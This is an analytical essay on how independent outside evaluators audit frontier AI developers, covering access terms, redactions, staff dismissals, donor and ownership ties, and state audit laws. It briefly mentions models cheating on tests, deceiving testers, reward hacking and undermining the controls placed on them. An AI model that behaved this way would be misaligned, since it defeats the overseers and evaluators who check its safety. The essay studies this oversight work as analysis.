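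Three people could not read everything themselves. According to Mother Jones, they wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement and reliability they considered much worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright.) One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. AI analysts may also share blind spots with the AI agents they investigate.

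OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said they had removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They acknowledged that the worry that developers might not call in outsiders after the next serious incident had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

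Evaluators rarely admit to this kind of pressure. The worry was about future access to developers, for other evaluators as well as METR. That worry doesn't show that the final report was wrong. But emphasis and tone affect what a busy reader remembers, and an evaluator can soften both without removing any facts.

### Who controls the report

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one developer could take its secrets to another. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once.

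Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

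One person told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. The reporters' questions may have helped, but the story itself didn't, because Reuters published it the following week.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work inside the company. The six METR employees can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News reported that Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

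Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Most evaluators will get less than this. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
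- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- In the top tier, they have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator there so far.

SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. A company has good reason to test a new evaluator before trusting it with secrets, but this arrangement also gives evaluators in the lowest tier an incentive to please Anthropic while Anthropic can still block their reports.

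Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners regulators place permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice to draw on. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The comparison is also weak because a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the agreement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

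### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The task and terms are different for each organization.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because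 it is unfavourable.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees therefore can't discuss a problem with Apollo in any depth without OpenAI knowing.

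Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish employees' statements that it can't verify independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

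Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the reviewers' access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

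| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | Agreed questions, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages them to share information | OpenAI chooses whom Apollo can interview | OpenAI approves them in advance |
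| Results the evaluator can't publish | None, apart from redactions | Unconfirmed statements by employees | Anything about internal-only models |
| What the developer can redact | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the evaluator disclose limits? | Yes, and it can dispute redactions | Yes, including refusals to confirm statements | Yes, including requests for access that OpenAI declined |

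The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could keep the most important findings from the public. Suppose an unreleased model deceives its testers in 6% of difficult conversations and the public model does so in 2%. Transluce could publish only the lower figure, although the higher one is probably a better predictor of how OpenAI's next release will behave. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also makes the final decision in disputes about access and redactions, so Transluce cannot appeal to anyone outside OpenAI and its foundation.

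METR will examine bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The two have also tentatively agreed on a test of the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models.

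Goodfire will study how models work internally to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but reporting to the public is secondary.

### Less than Altman promised

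OpenAI's terms fall well short of the access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what evaluators are missing.

Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, partly because OpenAI had set it up voluntarily, and thought the company had chosen its assessors well. But he noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House document, without mentioning Altman's pledge. The White House document required much less than the pledge, since it didn't specify how independent reviews should work.

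OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Anthropic had made the same point about standards when it announced its partnership with Accenture. The lack of standards explains why the two companies' terms differ, but not why OpenAI's are tighter, since both started from the same position a month apart.

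Both companies have legitimate reasons for some limits. Anthropic says that some of what it knows could help malicious actors, and that details of its training and computing power are commercially sensitive. A developer also can't easily undo a leak. But the same information is often relevant to how dangerous a model is, so a developer can give an honest reason for withholding almost anything an evaluator needs.

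### Three dismissals

Restrictions on talking to employees look more serious given that a few weeks earlier, at the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as adding, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

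Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Wang warned that employees would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

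OpenAI gave a different account. It first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. After they published their letter, it said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had described. The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes in full a statement in which the company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

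OpenAI fired three safety researchers and accused them of passing material to an outside safety organisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, which relayed the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The reports didn't identify the material or the organisation, so outsiders can't judge whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. The two accounts could both be partly true if the researchers thought their work required them to share things that OpenAI considered secret.

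The dismissals could weaken oversight whichever account is right. An employee who sees a colleague lose his job over contact with METR, without learning exactly what the colleague did wrong, has good reason to tell the next evaluator as little as possible. The evaluator would then find fewer problems, even if it was still willing to report them all.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI's November agreement with METR is evidence against this, although it covers less than METR wanted.

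### What Anthropic removed

METR's separate investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November, shows how much a developer can remove when its redaction rights are broad. METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

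Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR said in the report that it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts included an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. That analysis would be useful to anyone trying to predict what happens next.

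Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, especially for readers who already think AI is advancing too quickly, but it would justify hiding almost any good evidence about the speed of AI research.

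McCandlish also said that this project began well before Anthropic's embedded programme and was separate from it, so the project doesn't show how the narrower redaction rights in METR's October agreement work in practice. It may be a better guide to what could happen to Transluce's report, since OpenAI can also ask for the removal of non-public information in general.

An evaluator's right to disclose redactions helps readers less when redactions are routine. Suppose 20 of every 100 reports contain a passage that would embarrass the developer, another 30 contain trade secrets but nothing embarrassing, and the developer removes both. If evaluators always disclose redactions, 50 reports carry a notice. A reader who sees the notice knows there is a 40% chance that something embarrassing was removed, and that reports without one are complete. If the developer removes something from all 100 reports,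 every report carries the notice and the chance falls to 20%, which is what the reader would have guessed without it.

METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, mostly in a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know which parts of the argument they have to take on trust.

### Findings that developers would not have welcomed

METR has repeatedly published criticism of the companies that give it access. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, METR complained of having relatively little time to test the model and reported that it tended to cheat on tests, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. It later told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside testers had received early versions of o3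 as well as the final candidates for release. Both statements can be true, because an evaluator can receive the right model but too little time to test it.

In May 2026, METR reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about the danger of AI automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

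METR also criticized Anthropic's August report, which had a public version and a fuller private version shared with METR. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and told readers that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

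In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR published the review in the same month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public for the first time.

The evaluator told the public that Anthropic's report was misleading just before investors decided what the company was worth. It would hardly have done so if it were determined to please Anthropic, so this record suggests that access alone does not make an evaluator docile.

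But the November findings may have been less unwelcome than they seem. Amodei had already called for the industry to slow down, partly because AI was helping to build its successors, and METR's estimate supported his argument. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The criticism of the public risk report is therefore stronger evidence of METR's independence than the estimate is.

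The record also comes mostly from METR, which doesn't depend on fees. So the record can't show how Faculty will behave when its paying client dislikes a finding, or how a small evaluator will behave while it waits for promotion to a higher tier.

### Why a critical report can still leave things out

Published criticism shows that an evaluator reports some of the problems it finds, but not what share. Suppose one evaluator finds four serious problems at a developer and reports all four, while another finds twelve and reports four. Their published records look the same, although the second withheld eight problems. A reader would need to know how many problems each evaluator found to tell them apart.

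The problems an evaluator omits may also differ from those it publishes. It might criticise weak statistics in a risk report, which the developer can fix in the next edition, but leave out an employee's account of a manager ignoring a warning.

METR could show that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration only because METR had also read the private version. Checking METR's work in the same way would require its notes and early drafts as well as the finished report. The committee that will receive Transluce's unredacted findings will be able to see what OpenAI removed, but not what Transluce chose to leave out before handing them over.

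## Ownership, donor and career ties between AI developers and evaluators

Access agreements do not cover who owns an evaluator, who donates to it or where its staff used to work. Company announcements, donor lists and staff pages document many such ties between AI developers and evaluators. No published evidence shows that any of these ties has changed an AI evaluator's findings. Ownership is probably the strongest tie, because an owner can replace managers and cut budgets, and a job someone left years ago is probably the weakest.

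### Developers that buy their testers

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, a company whose software looks for security flaws in AI applications. A business that uses the software to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's now relies on a tool owned by one of the competitors. The purchase didn't silence a public critic, though, since businesses mostly used Promptfoo to test their own products.

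In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3bn for 49% of Scale AI, which mainly sells training data to AI developers but also publishes leaderboards comparing their models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, had already criticised Scale and similar companies for their financial incentives and conflicts of interest, and argued that their evaluations could be biased even if everyone acted in good faith. Maini had an interest of his own, since he also worked for DatologyAI, another training-data company.

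A bias towards Meta would be fairly easy to look for. Suppose Meta's models ranked sixth on both Scale's leaderboards and others before the deal, then rose to third on Scale's but stayed sixth on the others. One such jump could be chance, but the same pattern over several releases would be suspicious. Researchers used a similar comparison to find that Moody's favoured companies its shareholders also invested in, but nobody seems to have published one for Scale.

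Within days of the deal, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with the company. A developer doesn't want a competitor to learn what it is building, so an evaluator that sells a stake to one developer may lose access to the others.

### Goodfire and Hugging Face

OpenAI has hired Goodfire to study its models from the inside, but Goodfire has financial ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50m funding round in April 2025, and Menlo Ventures, which led the round, also owns part of Anthropic. Mowshowitz relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell.

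These ties create opposing incentives. An investor in Anthropic may gain if OpenAI looks careless. But Goodfire's shareholders could also profit if OpenAI came back with a better offer, which gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with it. For example, if shareholders saw a 10% chance of an offer $1bn above what Goodfire is worth alone, and a harsh public report would halve that chance, the report would cost them $50m on average (5% of $1bn). Goodfire may have few public findings to distort, though, because it writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

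The Information reported in August 2026 that the chipmaker Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and tests, for $12.9bn. Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading developers, and in November 2025 it committed to invest up to $10bn in Anthropic. If Hugging Face evaluated one of Anthropic's models under Nvidia's ownership, Nvidia could profit from a good result both as an investor and as a supplier.

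But Nvidia sells chips to the whole industry, so it would lose little if a bad report sent customers from one developer to another. It would lose much more from a finding that made people buy less AI. The Information also described the purchase as a way to build up open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, as "a counterweight to Anthropic". Nvidia therefore has conflicting interests in Anthropic's success, and knowing who owns Hugging Face isn't enough to predict which way Hugging Face's reports would lean.

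### SaferAI and Jaan Tallinn

Donors usually can't dismiss an evaluator's managers, but they can stop funding it. Critics most often discuss the case of SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on how they manage risk. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, SaferAI rates twelve companies on 65 criteria and consistently puts Anthropic first. The essay says SaferAI's primary funder is Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first major funding round and observes its board meetings. It adds that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects including the rating method, and that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy.

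Primary sources confirm Tallinn's two main links, to Anthropic and SaferAI. Anthropic announced in May 2021 that Tallinn had led its $124m investment round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, which covers grants from Tallinn's money, recommended $311,000 for SaferAI.

It is harder to establish whether he is SaferAI's *primary* funder. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, noted that SaferAI couldn't publish a detailed list of its funders but had several, both institutional and private, from the AI safety world. Without that list, outsiders can't tell whether $311,000 is most of SaferAI's income.

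The essay also contains numerical errors. It gives $336m both as the amount Coefficient Giving and its main funder have directed to AI safety since 2017 and as the total Coefficient Giving has distributed to all causes since 2011. It then describes a $37.8bn pledge as roughly seven times that amount, when it is more than a hundred times as much.

Twelve advisers helped Tallinn decide how much to give SaferAI by estimating how much good extra money would do at each applicant. He set how far he would defer to each adviser and could adjust the final amounts. Three of the advisers, in a section of the round called the Freedom Track, accounted for $307,000 of SaferAI's $311,000, while the six in the Main Track recommended nothing for it. The same three accounted for nearly half of METR's grant. One of them, Zvi Mowshowitz, later praised OpenAI for choosing METR as an assessor.

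Several evaluators were among the organisations recommended for grants, including these four:

| Evaluator | Recommended in 2025 | Part that depends on other donors giving too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SaferAI | $311,000 | $111,000 |
| METR | $548,000 | $428,000 |
| SecureBio | $754,000 | None |
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | $719,000 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says the matching is partly meant to make recipients more independent, since they must find other donors to claim the money. The amount for METR is less than 1% of what donors committed to it in the six months to August 2026. Losing Tallinn's funding would therefore have little effect on METR, but it might noticeably affect SaferAI.

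### What Anthropic's lower scores show

SaferAI has cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, and then to the equivalent of 1.7. (*Who Funds the Watchdogs* counts three cuts, but these figures show only two.) The cuts are good evidence that SaferAI will publish bad news about a company in which its donor invested, but weaker evidence about the ranking, because Anthropic stayed in first place.

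Tallinn may not want leniency. Fortune (2020) described him as an early backer of OpenAI who also gave money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works to make smarter-than-human AI safe. He was funding warnings about AI before Anthropic existed, and a donor who fears a technology has reason to fund people who will find its flaws. But such a donor might also sincerely believe that the world is safer if Anthropic stays ahead of less careful companies. He would then tolerate harsh scores for the whole industry as long as Anthropic's was the least harsh.

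The Future of Life Institute also ranked Anthropic first in its 2026 index, in which no company scored above a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. This gives SaferAI's ranking some support, although Tallinn co-founded that institute too. Anthropic may well deserve both first places, but a rater with no Anthropic investor among its founders or donors would be a better check.

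If such a rater scored the same companies on the same criteria, comparing the two sets of scores could reveal a bias that score cuts can't. For example, if SaferAI gave Anthropic 1.7 and the other rater gave it 1.4, while both gave OpenAI 1.5, the 0.3-point gap could suggest that SaferAI favors Anthropic. But with only a dozen companies, a difference of opinion about one criterion could produce the same gap.

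### Donors who hold AI shares

Besides Tallinn, at least two other early Anthropic investors have ties to charities that fund evaluators. Anthropic's 2021 announcement also listed Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Moskovitz's Good Ventures is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR lists Schmidt Sciences among its donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as principal supporters. Epoch AI lists about $34.6m from Coefficient Giving since March 2025. The 2021 list doesn't show who still holds shares, but early investors in Anthropic went on to pay for much of the testing.

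Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charities. Such a transfer addresses the worry that a donor will get richer from a mild report, but some financial interest remains because the charity has less to give away if its shares fall.

Suppose a charity holds $500m of a developer's shares and gives away 5% of their value each year, or $25m. A damning report cuts the share price by 10%, so the charity's yearly giving falls by $2.5m. If the evaluator that wrote the report receives a tenth of those grants, it loses $250,000 a year even though nobody decided to punish it. The charity could avoid this by selling the shares and investing in a broad mix of companies.

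The amounts may soon become much larger. The founders of Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to donate large portions of their stock after the companies go public, according to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*. A founder who donates shares directly can deduct their full market value and avoid tax on the gain, so charities are likely to receive shares instead of cash.

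Existing policies would stop some of this money from reaching evaluators. METR's ban on donations from employees of frontier AI companies should cover founders who still work there. FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it limits revenue from AI developers, and from charities acting on their behalf, to 10% of its total. Neither rule clearly covers an outside investor such as Tallinn, or a foundation that receives a founder's shares and chooses its own grantees.

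Losing one large donor can be as serious as losing one large client. Redwood Research, which worked with METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, reported revenue of $10m in 2023 and only $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Nothing suggests that a donor was punishing Redwood for a finding. A charity may record a grant in one year and spend it over several, and Redwood had $6.5m in assets, enough for more than two years at its 2024 spending. But an evaluator whose income can vary this much has a strong reason to keep its main donor happy.

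The essay also raises concerns about Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient Giving. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The essay found no evidence that his role there had influenced any grant, but claimed that no mechanism existed to prevent such influence. That claim goes too far, because Coefficient Giving bans its staff from trading shares on a restricted list or using confidential information to trade. Its policy also provides for other potential conflicts, although outsiders can't see how well the policy works.

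### Staff who own shares

An evaluator's employee who once worked for a developer may still own shares in it. Even a small holding can matter, because the employee may write the report. If they own $2m of the developer's shares and a harsh report would lower the share price by 2%, writing it would cost them $40,000. Few donors would lose a comparable proportion of their wealth.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from the evaluation of that developer. Apollo asks for fair market payment for its work but refuses payment that depends on the result. It also refuses other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

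Apollo's rule on shares leaves a gap if it covers only shares in the company under evaluation. An employee with shares in OpenAI could still test a model from Anthropic, and might gain if the model did badly. Requiring staff to sell all their shares in AI developers would close the gap, although people can't always sell shares in a private company when they want to.

No public record shows how many employees of evaluators hold such shares or what the shares are worth. Without that information, nobody can test whether employees who hold shares write milder reports than their colleagues.

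### A map of donors, companies and job moves

In November 2026 the researcher Bak-Coleman published an interactive map of links between AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations can do the most good. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities help to create evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators.

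One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs an organisation called Guidelight. Hedley was previously OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, a research fellow at a Georgetown centre with effective altruist funding, and head of the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Brundage and colleagues list his employer as a third organisation, the AI Underwriting Company.

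Evaluators also help fund one another. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, had about $125,000 left to distribute through Manifund and gave most of it to SaferAI. He disclosed that he had no significant relationship with anyone there and knew its director only from occasional chats at conferences. SaferAI's advisers include a former senior lobbyist for Microsoft.

These links are public and mostly easy to check on the organisations' own websites. Bak-Coleman warns that his map isn't exhaustive and that he used AI extensively to build it, so it may contain mistakes. More fundamentally, a former job can mean very different things. A map like this would show Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in a dispute over his contact with METR, as a former OpenAI employee, the same label it would give someone who left with valuable shares and a standing offer to return.

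Former employees also know things that outsiders don't, such as which records a developer keeps and which safety checks its staff tend to skip when rushed. In DeAngelo's terms, having worked for a developer may make an auditor more likely to find a flaw but less likely to report it. Suppose a former employee finds 80% of serious flaws and reports 75% of those, while an evaluator with no history in the industry finds 40% and reports them all. The former employee would still report more of the flaws, 60% against 40%.

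That argument excuses evaluators who hope to work for a developer less than those who have already left one, because a job they haven't started gives them no inside knowledge. Researchers could check whether evaluators who later joined a developer had written milder reports about it than their colleagues did. There may be too few such moves so far for a convincing answer, and most reports have several authors.

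Shared donors and friends could also weaken second opinions, because evaluators with these ties may hold similar views about which risks are worth testing and so leave out the same ones. If METR and Transluce reached the same conclusion about a model, a reader might treat this as two independent judgements even if both had left out the same risks. Dattani's roles at both organisations don't show that either would copy or protect the other.

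### What a reasonable outsider would think

METR's conflict-of-interest policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, contains a test for staff who work on a risk assessment. They write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable person with no connection to METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published all this. METR says it tries to reduce conflicts and discloses any that remain in its reports on companies.

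This is close to the SEC's test of independence in appearance, except that METR applies it to itself. People inside an organisation may be poor judges of what looks normal to everyone else, especially in a field where many of them share donors and former employers. The passage concerns the staff on a particular assessment, while Bak-Coleman applies the test to the whole network of donors and companies, asking readers to imagine that oil companies' owners were funding a charity called "Carboniferous Giving", which funded the companies' inspectors.

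Most people would distrust those inspectors. The comparison leaves out that some AI donors funded warnings about AI before they invested in the companies now under evaluation, but Bak-Coleman anticipates this objection and argues that individual intentions aren't the point. Even accurate reports won't reassure the public if it doesn't believe the evaluator is independent.

METR could measure how these ties affect outsiders' trust by giving one random group of readers a report on its own and another group the same report with a full list of the donors, former employers and shareholdings behind it. If 70% of the first group trusted the findings but only 45% of the second did, the ties would fail METR's own test. The result would not show whether the findings were right.

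## Rules and proposals to keep AI auditors independent

METR judges its own conflicts of interest because no American law yet governs them. Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, and most of their provisions take effect in 2028 or 2029. Both states still let developers choose their auditors. Researchers have proposed bigger changes, such as a shared fund to pay auditors, random assignment of auditors and compulsory insurance, but no frontier developer works under any of these yet.

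| Text | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Ties it bars | Who checks the auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | A financial interest in each other, and pay that depends on results | Silent |
| California AB 1405 | Silent | Silent, but it allows a reasonable fee | Any interest likely to impair independence, auditing one's own work, some job moves | A state agency, after a complaint |
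| California SB 813 | The developer, from a list the state approves | The developer may pay market rates | Control by the developer, and pay that depends on results | A state agency, which can suspend approval |
| New York RAISE Act | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| White House accord | The developer | No rule reported | No rule reported | No rule reported |

### The Illinois audit

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The rule applies to companies with more than $500m in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI but don't require audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

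Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act doesn't define the phrase, and read literally, it doesn't cover a developer and auditor that share an owner. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, so Goodfire presumably couldn't audit Anthropic. But if Anthropic sold its stake, neither company would have a financial interest in the other, even though Menlo Ventures would still own part of both.

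The Act also defines a broader term, "affiliate," which includes companies under common control, but uses it to count a developer's revenue, not to test an auditor's independence. An independence test based on that term would still not cover a minority shareholder, as Berkshire Hathaway was at Moody's.

A court might count ordinary business, such as Accenture's dealings with Anthropic, as a financial interest, or it might limit the phrase to things like shares and loans.

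The audit is narrow. Developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the auditor reports whether they have "substantially complied" and how good their internal controls are. An honest auditor could therefore pass a developer that followed a weak framework.

The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may stop it from taking notes or copies. This protects secrets but makes it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work, because the second couldn't see what the first had relied on.

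State officials get the same redacted report as the public. The developer can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep a full copy, though the Act doesn't expressly give officials the right to see it. A Financial Express columnist who invests in start-ups suggested that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold.

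Illinois can fine a developer up to $1m for its first violation, such as failing to get an audit, and up to $3m for each later one. Even for a company with only $500m in annual revenue, a $1m fine is 0.2% of that revenue. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that hides a finding. It also doesn't limit how long an auditor can serve, what else the auditor can sell to the developer, or when its staff can take jobs there. So the Act doesn't change the chance of dismissal (k) or the value of keeping the client (q) in the reporting condition from the economic models.

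The Act requires each audit report to name the people who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

### California's register and its approved verifiers

California's AB 1405 has the strictest wording on conflicts of interest. From 2029, auditors who check whether a company's AI controls comply with state law must register with a state agency. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids an audit if the auditor has any "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. This wording is close to the SEC's test of independence in appearance. The ban could cover a shared investor and Accenture's other business with Anthropic, although a reasonable audit fee alone doesn't count against the auditor.

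Auditors also can't evaluate their own work, a rule that would have stopped Andersen from auditing partnerships it had helped Enron design. They can't assign anyone who worked for the developer on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. The people doing an audit can't look for a job with the developer while it is under way.

An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. Legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor can apply for a job with the developer within days of signing the report.

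The agency can investigate an auditor after a complaint, remove it from the register and refer it to the state's attorney general. The law also protects an auditor's employees if they report misconduct. But both measures depend on someone reporting a problem, and they don't help against a mild report caused by bias, because the developer likes the result and the auditor's staff share the bias.

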